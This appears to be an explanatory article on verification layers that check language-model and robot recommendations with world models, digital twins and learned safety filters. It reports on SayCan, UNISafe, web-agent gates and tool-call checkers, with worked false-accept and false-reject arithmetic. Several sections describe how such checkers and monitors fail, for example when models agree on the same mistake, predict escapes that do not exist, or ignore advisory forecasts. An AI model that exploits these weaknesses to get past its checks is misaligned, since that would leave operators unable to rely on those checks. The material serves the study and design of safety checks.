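# Checking a language model's recommendations with a learned world model: how verification layers work and where they fail

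## How a second model checks a recommendation before it is released

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to generate text. Many systems now use one to recommend actions, such as a robot's movement, a click on a web page or a dose of a drug. These recommendations can read well and still be wrong. A verification layer adds a second model that checks each recommendation before a person or machine acts on it. A fixed rule then releases the recommendation, blocks it or returns it for revision. In many designs, the second model is a world model, which predicts what the action would cause. Others use a guard model, which classifies text or actions by comparing them with written rules, or a model that grades answers.

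### One recommendation, from proposal to fallback

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a simulated chemical plant that clearly illustrates each part of the arrangement. The plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. A pump returns some of the condensed liquid to the top of the column, and a spare pump is on standby. In one of their 20 fault scenarios the running pump trips. If nobody intervenes, the column runs short of liquid and a protective interlock shuts the plant down about seven minutes later.

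A language model, called the proposer, receives the plant's measurements, its alarms, a ranked list of likely faults and the relevant facts about the equipment. It may recommend up to three commands from a fixed list, and it has to justify them. An obvious recommendation here is to start the spare pump.

The checker is the separate model that evaluates the proposal before release. Vyas and Mercangöz compared several checkers, including a digital twin, which is a running copy of the plant simulation. The software runs the twin forward for 30 minutes from the plant's state at the moment of decision, once with the proposed command and once with no command.

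A gate turns the checker's output into a decision. This one accepts the command outright if the forecast shows the disturbed quantities returning to acceptable values and staying there for at least two minutes, without crossing a protective limit or raising a new high-priority alarm. Otherwise, the gate sends the proposer the reason for the rejection, and the proposer may try again, up to a maximum of four proposals.

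If no proposal passes, this system falls back on the best rejected one, provided the twin forecasts a better outcome from it than from doing nothing. Otherwise, the software sends no new command. The ordinary controllers and protective interlocks keep working throughout, and the language model cannot override them.

When no agent acts, the plant shuts down in 18 of the 20 scenarios, so sending no command is not a safe default. The fallback needs as much design as the check. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026), a design proposal for linked simulations, recommends a fallback that is simple, independent and validated beforehand, and that aims to preserve safety or minimum service rather than optimize operation. If a person is available, the system can ask for help, as does KnowNo, a robot planner described in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026). Its designers set a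 score threshold using example instructions whose correct actions were known. The robot acts if exactly one candidate action clears the threshold and otherwise asks for help. The language model itself produces the score, so KnowNo has a gate and a fallback but no separate checker.

When GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, made repeated proposals during each fault, the plant shut down in nine scenarios without any check and in five when the twin checked the proposals. Vyas and Mercangöz also tried a second call to the same language model as the checker, and the plant shut down in eleven scenarios. That checker approved some proposals that preceded shutdowns and rejected others that could have helped the plant recover. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so the difference between nine and eleven may be due to chance.

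The twin's result has a different weakness, because the twin used the same equations as the simulated plant and started from its true state. Neither would be possible with a real plant. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* states more generally that a simulator's approval guarantees nothing until someone has measured the simulator's error against real outcomes.

### What a world model predicts

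Researchers in control and reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, used world models well before anyone attached one to a language model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that describe their predictions in text, define one as a function:

ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is a candidate action, and ŝₜ₊₁ is the next state predicted by the model M. The state may be a set of temperatures and pressures, the text of a web page, or a patient's record. Importantly, M can predict the next state for actions that nobody has taken.

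To predict further ahead, the software uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. The number of steps is called the prediction horizon, and errors accumulate with each step. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which language models scored above 75% at identifying the correct next state but rarely above 65% when tested on agreement with a full procedure.

World models get their knowledge of transitions from different sources. One approach is to record many examples of a state, an action and the state that followed, then train a model to predict the next state from the current state and action. This works very well in small, regular worlds. On text simulations of household tasks and school science, Li and colleagues report single-step accuracy of about 99%, with little gain beyond about 20,000 recorded sequences. In a simulated web shop, which is more open-ended,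 accuracy was still improving at 70,000. The learned knowledge is stored in the model's weights, where engineers cannot easily inspect it.

A developer without such records can prompt an existing language model to describe what would happen next. This takes almost no setup, but the predictions are limited by what the model has already learned about the domain. Where it has learned too little, it may generate an outcome that is plausible but unfounded.

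The remaining option is a simulator written as code. The plant's twin is one such simulator, with 113 variables and equations from chemical engineering. A language model can also write the code. In *TESS* (2026), a planner for simulated household tasks, the language model writes one Python function for the effect of each type of action, such as opening or sitting, and another for its preconditions. A few dozen types cover the household, because opening a fridge and opening a cabinet change the world in much the same way. Code gives the same answer every time, and a person can read it. But somebody must be able to write down the rules, and any error in a rule will recur whenever it is used. Li and colleagues therefore favour code where the rules are fixed and known, training where records are plentiful, and prompting where records are scarce.

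### From a prediction to a verdict

If the twin forecasts a peak pressure of 1.21 bar at the top of the column, that number alone doesn't determine whether the gate should release the command. The gate also needs safety rules, which are written constraints it can check the predicted consequences against, or a value function, which assigns each state a number for how good it is. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a position paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two university groups, accordingly separates predicting the next state from signals of reward or verification.

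One of the plant's stricter gates shows how much the rule adds. For each monitored quantity with an upper limit, Vyas and Mercangöz define a safety margin:

margin = (limit − predicted value) / (limit − normal value)

The margin to a protective limit is 1 at normal operation and 0 at the limit. The gate rejects a command if the forecast crosses any protective limit, or if the smallest margin in the 30-minute forecast is more than 0.2 lower than it would be with no action. For example, column pressure is normally 1.0 bar and the interlock acts at 1.35 bar. If the command would lead to a peak of 1.21 bar, the smallest margin is 0.14/0.35, or 0.4. If doing nothing would lead to a peak of 1.07 bar, the smallest margin is 0.8. The command lowers the margin by 0.4, so the gate rejects it even though the pressure would stay below the limit.

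The gate in the pump example instead uses the same forecasts to rank proposals when none restores normal operation. It ranks proposals that avoid a shutdown above those that don't, and later shutdowns above earlier ones. It counts unmet recovery targets only to break ties. A command that the margin rule rejects could rank first here. Neither design lets gains elsewhere offset a shutdown, as a weighted average would. *ADMITBench* (2026), an evaluation framework for industrial advice from language models, applies this principle more generally by giving no overall score to a proposal that fails any hard requirement, whether on evidence, authority or simulated consequences.

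Even good rules cannot correct a bad prediction from the world model. Li and colleagues describe cases from simulated shopping in which the predicted page closely resembled the real one but lacked the product the agent was looking for. Such a prediction scores well on most measures of textual similarity but is useless for the decision at hand, and a checker that relies on it may well reject the correct action. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* adds that a confidently wrong substitute for the real environment can be worse than no substitute.

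### Before the text, during planning, or after the proposal

A world model can run before the language model writes anything. *The Mouth Is Not the Brain* (Niimi, 2026) trains a small network on about 53,000 Amazon smartphone reviews to learn which brands, price tiers, ratings and buyer habits occur together. The network assigns each combination an energy, a number that is lower for more plausible combinations. Moving Apple phones from the middle price tier to the entry tier raised the energy by 7.4%, while the same change for minor brands lowered it by 1.0%, which fits the smartphone market. An adapter converts the network's internal state into input for GPT-2, an early language model, which then writes a review.

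Adding the energy network lowered the prediction error (cross-entropy) on held-out reviews to 3.32, from 3.52 when the adapter received the raw attributes directly. But no component checks the finished review or can reject it. The network also doesn't predict what follows an action, so it is a world model in a looser sense than the formula above.

When a planning system searches with a world model, the agent generates several candidate actions, the model predicts the result of each, and the agent takes the one with the best prediction. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this in a game with several players, using a language model to predict the board. The method helped mainly when the moves of all the players were known. Without that knowledge, the predicted gain grew as the agent considered more candidates, but the real gain did not. This happens because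 some predictions are too optimistic by chance, and picking the highest of many favours those.

A verification layer acts after the proposer has finished a recommendation. Li and colleagues treat verification as a distinct role for world models and order the methods by how strongly they intervene. The mildest accepts or rejects a single action. Others rank a handful of finished candidates, or send the whole set back for rewriting when none is good enough. Ranking is similar to search and shares its bias towards candidates that the world model happens to overrate. An accept-or-reject check is less prone to this bias because it doesn't select for the highest score, though repeated attempts bring some of it back.

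### Advisory and binding checks

A check is advisory if the proposer may ignore its result, and binding if it can stop the proposal. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) defines verification as a binding check in which a component other than the proposal's author reaches the verdict and a controller enforces it, so that the verdict is "not returned as advice the generator may ignore".

Language models make poor use of advice from a world model. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) let nine models that handle both images and text simulate an action before taking it. For the navigation, robot manipulation and box-pushing tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Even so, some models used it in fewer than 1% of cases. Models misused about 15% of the predictions, and performance sometimes fell, by up to 5%. In the interactive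 tasks, most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the simulator than without it.

Qian and colleagues also ran a version that instructed the model to simulate first. This instruction does not make the check binding, because the model still decides what to do with the forecast. The models they tested date from the GPT-5 generation or earlier. Newer ones may use such a tool better, but they could still act against a good forecast.

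Some systems combine hard checks with a second model's judgement. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an assistant for cars whose checks return either hard or advisory findings. A hard finding, such as a command that uses an identifier the assistant never observed, always forces a revision. An advisory finding counts only if a second language model confirms it, and that model cannot overturn a hard finding. If the second model judges badly, the system may therefore miss a warning, but it still won't release a proposal that a hard check has stopped.

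A bad check also does more harm when it can block a recommendation. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) requires, at minimum, that a check's alarms separate good outcomes from bad ones in actual use before the check may block anything. A check can accurately detect the property it is named for and still fail this test if that property has nothing to do with whether the product works for its users. A check can also miss errors, because a rule written as program logic passes every error it does not cover, as Afoud and Wu point out.

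Their own small pilot tested binding checks on an agent answering questions that require four linked facts. Without verification, the agent answered none of the questions in ten runs, all of which ended at a step limit or a usage limit. With checks and no separate planning stage, it answered eight of ten and declined the other two. The ten runs used only five distinct questions, so the result is better evidence of how checks affect the way runs end than of how they affect accuracy.

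### Counting what a check lets through

A check has four possible outcomes. It can release a sound proposal, block a wrong or harmful one, release a wrong or harmful one (a false accept), or block a sound one (a false reject).

Take 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The checker passes 20% of the wrong ones and blocks 5% of the sound ones.

| | Released | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
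| Sound | 855 | 45 (false rejects) | 900 |
| Wrong | 20 (false accepts) | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The system releases 875 recommendations, and 20 of them are wrong. The error rate among released recommendations is 2.3%, down from 10%. However, the system also blocks 125 recommendations, and 45 of those (36%) are sound.

The check prevents 80 wrong releases and causes 45 needless blocks. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the check reduces total damage if a wrong release does more than 45/80, or about 0.56, times as much damage as a needless block. That is clearly true for a harmful drug dose but less obvious at the chemical plant, because blocking the command to start the spare pump may itself cause the shutdown.

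The checker also becomes less useful as the model it checks improves. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the checker stays the same. It catches 8 wrong ones and blocks about 50 sound ones, so roughly six in seven blocks are mistakes. The check is worth having only if releasing a wrong recommendation does more than six times as much damage as blocking a sound one. The people who handle the blocked cases will also notice that most of them were fine, and may start approving them without careful review.

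Measured rates can be much worse than those in the example. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) describes a verifier that checked 229 completed retail tasks, of which 137 were wrong. It rejected 83 of the wrong results (61%) and 16 of the 92 correct ones (17%). Of the 130 results it did not reject, 54 (42%) were wrong, although in six of those the agent had not claimed to have finished. In a smaller trial on airline tasks, the verifier again rejected 61% of the wrong results (25 of 41), but it rejected 41% of the correct ones (7 of 17). The samples are small, but the difference suggests that a false-reject rate measured on one kind of task is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

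The same caution applies even more to the 20% in the worked example, which has to be measured on the proposer's own mistakes. A developer can easily get such a figure by planting errors in sound recommendations, such as swapping the number of a pump, and counting how many the checker passes. But a proposer's real mistakes tend to look right to a language model, and a checker built from similar data may miss the same ones. If the checker passes 20% of the planted errors but 60% of the real ones, the system releases 60 wrong recommendations among 915, an error rate of 6.6% where the developer expects 2.3%. The developer can't detect this difference from the log of blocked proposals, because false accepts never appear in it.

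## Robots: learned models of what is physically possible

A language model can recommend an action that its robot cannot carry out. If someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?", the model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that doesn't have one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system built at Google to prevent this. SayCan is now dated, but it is a simple example of how a second model can correct a language model about the physical world.

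### SayCan: usefulness times feasibility

The robot had a fixed list of short skills, each with a text label such as "find a sponge". The language model, Google's PaLM, didn't write a plan freely. Instead, the software read off the probability PaLM gave each label as the next step in answering the instruction. A learned value function then estimated, from the robot's camera image, how likely the robot was to complete that skill from where it stood. Ahn and colleagues trained this function by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, which is why its output can serve as a probability. The software multiplied the two numbers:

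score = p(label | instruction) × p(success | current state, label)

The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, the software added that skill's label to the text, and the process repeated until "done" scored highest.

Suppose the drink has spilled and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, three of the skills might score as follows.

| Skill | Usefulness (language model) | Feasibility (value function) | Product |
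|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 |

The language model alone would choose to pick up the sponge. The value function overrules that choice because the robot can't pick up something it can't see, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

This rule ranks skills but sets no minimum score, so if every option is poor, the robot still takes the least poor one. Unlike a world model, the value function predicts only the chance that a skill will succeed, not the state that follows, so it can't show that the arm will knock over a glass on the way.

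Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged its plans correct for 84% of the instructions when it used both the language model's score and the value function's, and for 67% when it used the language model's score alone. The robot didn't carry out the plans made without the value function, so the comparison covers only planning. With both scores, the robot completed 74% of the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real one.

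The value function raised SayCan's success rate most where the right plan depended on the robot's situation. Eleven instructions were tested with the task at different stages of completion. For example, the robot might already be holding the can it was told to put on the counter. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly with the value function and 18% without it. When the instruction spelled out what to move where, both versions scored 93%.

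The value function also accounted for 35% of all errors. One possible reason is that it came from controllers trained by reinforcement learning, while the robot could also run controllers that imitated human demonstrations, because these succeeded more often. In those cases, the value function estimated the success of a different controller from the one moving the arm. It also scored only one skill at a time. SayCan correctly planned all 21 requests involving a drawer but completed only 33% of them, because the skills failed when the robot had to chain them together.

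### From a list of skills to direct control

The survey *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contrasts systems that separate planning from movement, such as SayCan, with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. RT-2 introduced this approach, and later examples include π0. These models don't choose from a list of labelled skills, so they produce no skill scores that SayCan's value function could multiply.

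Newer robot models still need a physical check. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, ran π0.5, a successor to π0, on LIBERO-10, a standard set of simulated tasks. It completed 88.0% of them, but only 70.5% of the runs were free of violations such as pushing the wrong object or pressing too hard. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, point out that these models mostly learn by copying demonstrations, so they may never learn to respond to hazards that the demonstrations don't contain. The models may also ignore a safety instruction unlike any in their training data. Tabbara and colleagues therefore argue for a separate check while the robot is running.

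### Latent safety filters, step by step

Control engineers call such a check a safety filter. It monitors proposed actions and replaces only those that would lead to failure. Traditional filters need equations for how the robot and its surroundings move, plus a formula for what counts as failure, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. Nobody can write these down for sweets spilling out of a soft bag. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) instead learned both from camera data, for a robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles.

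The researchers first built a world model, for which they recorded 1,300 sequences of images and actions: 1,000 of random movement, 150 in which the arm grasped the bag without spilling it, and 150 in which the bag spilled. An existing image network compressed each pair of camera images into a latent state z, a long list of numbers. A second network learned to predict the next latent state from recent states and the action.

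Next, they labelled the images in which sweets had visibly spilled and trained a classifier on the labels to use in place of written safety rules. The classifier's output, ℓ(z), is positive for a safe state and negative for a failure.

A state can look safe when a spill is already unavoidable, for instance just after the arm has yanked the bag upwards. Reachability analysis finds these states by computing a safety value for each one:

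V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the predicted state after action a, and V(z) is the worst safety margin the robot will meet if it takes the best available action at every step from now on. Suppose the current margin ℓ(z) is 0.6 and the three possible actions lead to states with values of −0.4, −0.1 and 0.2. The best value is 0.2, so V is 0.2 and the robot can still avoid failure. Without the third action, V would be −0.1, and the robot would eventually fail whatever it did, even though its current state is safe.

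In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged only step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

Latent states contain too many numbers to calculate V exactly, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated it by reinforcement learning. They used the world model's predictions as the practice environment, so they did not have to spill any more real sweets. The same training produced the fallback, a controller that always chooses the action with the highest predicted V.

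Fifteen times a second, the gate uses the world model to predict the state one step ahead if the robot takes the proposed action. If V of the predicted state is above 0.3, the robot carries out the action; otherwise the fallback takes over. One step is enough because V already accounts for what could happen later.

The filter needs only the proposed action and the camera images, so it can check any controller, whether or not a language model drives it. No language model proposed the actions in these experiments. Nakamura and colleagues tested the same filter on a person operating the arm remotely and on two controllers trained by imitation. One controller had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the experimenters had sealed the opening. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a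 single sweet each. The other controller had learned a good grasp and spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

In the simulated block task, a red block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it, and the success rate rose from 64% to 80%. The unfiltered controller toppled blocks that often even though its training had included a penalty for doing so. A rival filter that estimated the probability of a violation was very sensitive to its threshold. Halving the threshold reduced violations from 28% to 22% but raised the share of unfinished runs from 4% to 70%.

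The true V can be calculated for a simulated car avoiding one obstacle, so the filter's errors can be counted. The filter passed about 1% of the states from which a crash was unavoidable and rejected about 3% of the safe ones. These rates apply to a simple problem with plentiful training data. Nobody knows the true V for the bag of sweets, and Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal safety guarantee.

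### Predicting an escape that doesn't exist

The same filter worked on Skittles bags in new colours and on a table covered with a black cloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image network recognized the new bags as similar objects, while the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this kind of error more clearly. A simulated car must avoid two forbidden regions, but the training data contain no examples of it entering one of them. When the software predicts a path into that region, the world model's prediction shows the car jumping instantly to a safe place elsewhere, because the model generates scenes like those in its training data.

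V comes from the world model's predictions, so if they wrongly show an escape, V will be too high and the filter will allow the dangerous action. The fallback learned from the same predictions, so it may choose a dangerous action too.

A filter that checks only whether the predicted scene looks familiar can miss unsafe states, because the world model can predict a scene that looks familiar but is false. Seo and colleagues tested this on a car, using training data that contained no failures. Their filter detected 56% of the unsafe states when it checked only the familiarity of the predicted state, and 87% when it checked the state and action together.

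### Disagreement as a warning

Their own method, UNISafe, recognized 95%. It adds a group of small networks, five for the robot tasks and ten for the car, that start from different random weights and learn from the same recordings to predict the next latent state. Their predictions are similar where recordings are plentiful and tend to diverge where there are none.

Disagreement has to be separated from ordinary randomness. Each network therefore predicts a range of outcomes, and the software computes

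u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H, the entropy, measures how spread out a prediction is. If all five networks predict the same wide range, u is zero: the outcome is random, but the networks agree on how random. If each predicts a different narrow range, u is large, because the data didn't settle what would happen.

To set the threshold for u in the block task, Seo and colleagues used 100 recordings held out of training. For each recording, they found the level that 95% of its steps stayed below, and they took the 96th smallest of these 100 levels as the threshold. For a new recording of the same kind, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its steps will stay below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of unfamiliar dangers, since there are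 no examples of those to calibrate on.

UNISafe counts any step above the threshold as a failure, like a spill, and recomputes V. The robot then turns back before it reaches a situation the world model can't predict, and the fallback also learns to avoid such situations.

Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. They ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

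| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without u | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, without separating randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had about 100 fewer failures per 1,000 runs than the plain filter, and more successes. But it also intervened five times as often and left more runs unfinished. Separating out randomness matters because without it, the filter avoided only another 20 failures and left 200 more runs unfinished (last row).

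On a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the plain filter. The researchers also made the robot stop and ask for human help when the networks disagree about where the fallback leads, since it then has no reliable prediction for either the proposed action or the fallback.

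UNISafe still failed in a fifth of the simulated runs. The world model can make wrong predictions even in familiar situations, and networks trained on the same recordings can agree on the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares the world model's predictions with what the sensors then measure. When recent errors have been large, the filter checks a wider range of possible states and uses the lowest V among them. Comparing predictions with measurements can reveal mistakes that all the networks share, but only after the robot has acted.

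Neither method helps if the latent state leaves out the details needed to tell safe scenes from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, a 2026 comparison of filter designs, notes that a safe and an unsafe scene can share one latent state. The filter must then make the same decision for both.

### Adding language

Some recent systems use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to judge the predicted outcomes. In *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), the robot's controller proposes several action sequences, a world model predicts the result of each, and the vision-language model picks one. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) does the same, but has the vision-language model describe each predicted outcome before choosing. Outcomes often look identical over very short horizons, so the software first chains several predictions together.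 *Do What You Say* (2025) uses ten parallel simulations instead of a learned world model. GPT-4o compares images from before and after each action sequence, and the search stops at the first sequence it approves.

These designs depend on the vision-language model recognizing failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 500 simulated images, half of which showed that the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy, at 75.8%, but recognized only 56.4% of the failures, so as a checker it would have passed nearly half of them. Several other models labelled almost every image as safe.

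Tabbara and colleagues used language to state the safety rule and a learned safety value, V, to judge safety. A person writes a rule such as "avoid the milk box", and π0.5's image-and-language encoder combines it with the camera images and the robot's position, so V can differ for the same scene when the rule changes. They trained V on labels calculated from the simulator's exact distances.

In a simulated grasping task with 50 scenes, this filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% but also cut task success from 100% to 40%. The wording of the rule affected what the filter blocked. When the controller steered towards the object named in the rule, the robot touched it in 26% of runs, compared with 74% when it steered towards an unnamed object. With objects that were not in the training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the wording made little difference. Simple task controllers that ignored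 the rule proposed the actions, so the experiment doesn't show how the filter would work with a language model proposing them.

Bolla tested checkers on vision-language-action models, again in simulation. The checker predicts the result of the model's proposed movement over the next half second. If it predicts a violation, it compares 15 alternatives from the same model and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. When the checker was an exact copy of the simulator, the share of safe runs rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on the main benchmarks.

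Learned checkers did much worse at choosing between actions. Bolla measured how often they rated a randomly chosen unsafe case as more dangerous than a safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. Across different situations, the best checker scored 0.864, and a version that never saw the proposed action scored the same. Among 16 candidate actions at the same moment, the checkers that saw the action scored only 0.551 to 0.560. They had learned which situations were dangerous, but little about which action was safe. This may be partly because only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions in the training data included both safe and unsafe candidates.

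Even the exact simulator needed accurate object positions. With a typical position error of about 3 mm, it lost 70% of its safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another.

Choosing among proposals can't help when all of them are unsafe. On one set of tasks, all 64 candidates were unsafe in 43% of the cases where the original proposal was unsafe. Bolla therefore added two fallback movements: lifting the arm, and lifting it away from the nearest object. For π0.5, a filter that tried only these movements when a proposal looked unsafe came within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's safety on one set of tasks and 3.5 on the other. The full filter took 5 to 8 seconds on average to deal with an unsafe proposal, but the robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second.

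## Web agents: simulating a step before taking it

A web agent is a program in which a language model reads web pages and chooses what to click or type. It has more time to check an action than a robot arm that needs a new decision every quarter of a second. But it often can't undo the action afterward. The browser's back button won't reverse a payment, restore a deleted account or cancel an order.

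A common way to improve a language model's answers is to generate many and check each one. This carries no risk for a mathematics problem, but a web agent would have to take each action to check it. As Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) point out in *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, nobody wants an agent to make several payments in the hope that one of them is right. A web agent therefore needs a way to compare actions without taking them.

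### Propose, predict, choose

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) describes WebDreamer, a web agent that predicts the results of several possible actions before taking one. A world model describes the page each action would lead to, and the agent takes the action whose predicted page scores best against the task. In tree search, an earlier method, the agent tries an action on the real site, looks at the result, then goes back and tries another. WebDreamer performed competitively with tree search and was four to five times as efficient. It also doesn't need to go back, which live websites often don't allow.

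WMA, another early web agent, follows the same steps. Its world model predicts changes to the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's buttons, links and other elements.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* that both designs make the agent take one of the candidates even if all of them are bad. SayCan, the robot planner, had the same problem.

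### How well a model can learn an environment

Any such check depends on how well the world model predicts. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured prediction accuracy in five text environments. In four of them, they let GPT-4o act and recorded sequences of its actions and their results: 40,000 each from ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (school science) and TextWorld (text adventures), and 70,000 from WebShop (a simulated online shop). For the fifth, StableToolBench, which simulates calls to software tools, they used 160,000 public examples. They kept the failed attempts because a world model also has to predict what happens when an action goes wrong.

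The researchers then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They formatted each recording as a dialogue between the agent and the environment, and trained each model to predict the environment's next response and a success signal, which is 1 if the task is now complete and 0 otherwise. A prediction counts as correct only if both the text and the signal match the recording exactly.

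| Environment | Best model prompted with three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 48.9% | not measured |

Fine-tuning a small model worked better than prompting a much larger one in every environment. For the scores near 99% in ALFWorld and SciWorld, the world model had the advantage of a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent can't see, such as what is in a closed drawer. It had no such description in TextWorld, where the exact-match score is also too strict because the same state can be worded in several ways.

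The last column measures whether plans made inside the world model work outside it. Li and colleagues had seven agents attempt tasks inside the world model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. GPT-4o completed 29.4% of the WebShop tasks directly, but only 16.5% of its plans from the world model succeeded when replayed, a ratio of 0.56.

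WebShop has a higher exact-match score than TextWorld but a much lower consistency ratio, mainly because its search results are too varied for the world model to predict. A plan to buy the third product on a list the model invented is useless in the real shop. Starting the simulation from real search results raised GPT-4o's consistency ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1. This suggests that the agent should take harmless steps, such as searching, on the real site and simulate the step it can't undo.

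A high average can also hide badly overoptimistic predictions. In TextWorld, all of GPT-4o-mini's plans succeeded inside the fine-tuned Qwen model, but only 69% succeeded in the real game. A checker relying on this world model would have approved every plan, including the 31% that failed. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to weaker agents taking actions unlike those in the GPT-4o recordings.

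One remedy tested in SciWorld was to train on recordings from four different agents, keeping the total at 4,000. The ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 for GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't one of the four, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was. A developer who replaces the proposer should therefore test the world model again, even if the website hasn't changed.

### A gate at the checkout

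In WebShop, buying a product ends the task, so the agent can't correct a wrong purchase. Li and colleagues use a world model to check this one action. When the agent is about to buy, the world model predicts the outcome, and the purchase goes ahead only if it predicts success. Otherwise, the agent continues shopping. Li and colleagues varied the maximum number of checks per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by each of four of the seven agents.

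| Agent | No check | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

All seven agents did better with the gate at every limit, although many gains were only one to three percentage points. More checks didn't reliably help. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's context and push its behaviour away from what the world model learned. Each new attempt also gives a wrong purchase another chance to pass.

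Buying the wrong product and buying nothing both count as failures in these percentages, so they don't show how many wrong purchases the gate stopped or how many correct ones it blocked. A gate that turned every wrong purchase into no purchase would be very valuable to customers, but it wouldn't raise the success rate.

### Predicting the result of a tool call

Agents also act through tool calls, which are structured commands to other software, such as a request to book a particular flight. Guo and colleagues trained one model, Cohere's Command R7B, both to write these calls and to predict their results. For the prediction training, they used logs of users' requests, the calls made and the results. They argue that companies already have large amounts of such data, including many failed calls from which a model can learn to recognize failure.

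When a request arrives, the model writes several candidate function calls and predicts the result of each. The software picks the call with the highest predicted probability of success and runs only that one. On held-out requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, accuracy was 84.3% with one candidate and 88.4% with 64. Most of the gain came from the first eight candidates.

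The method also made the model more consistent. Guo and colleagues ran each request 32 times. All 32 runs were correct for 67.1% of requests without the method, and for 78.1% when the model chose between just two candidates in each run.

The version described so far must run a call even if the model predicts that every candidate will fail. Another version refuses the request unless the best candidate's predicted probability of success is above 0.92. About 94.5% of the calls this version ran were correct, regardless of the number of candidates. It refused 23.8% of requests with one candidate and 13.3% with 64.

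By these figures, if the system handled 1,000 requests with 64 candidates each and never refused, about 116 calls would be wrong. With refusals, it would reject about 133 requests and run the other 867 calls, of which about 48 would be wrong. Refusing therefore prevents about 68 wrong calls but also blocks about 65 correct ones, which is worthwhile for payments but not for looking up the weather. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model rejects many of its own correct calls. They attribute this to training data in which successful calls had come to greatly outnumber failures.

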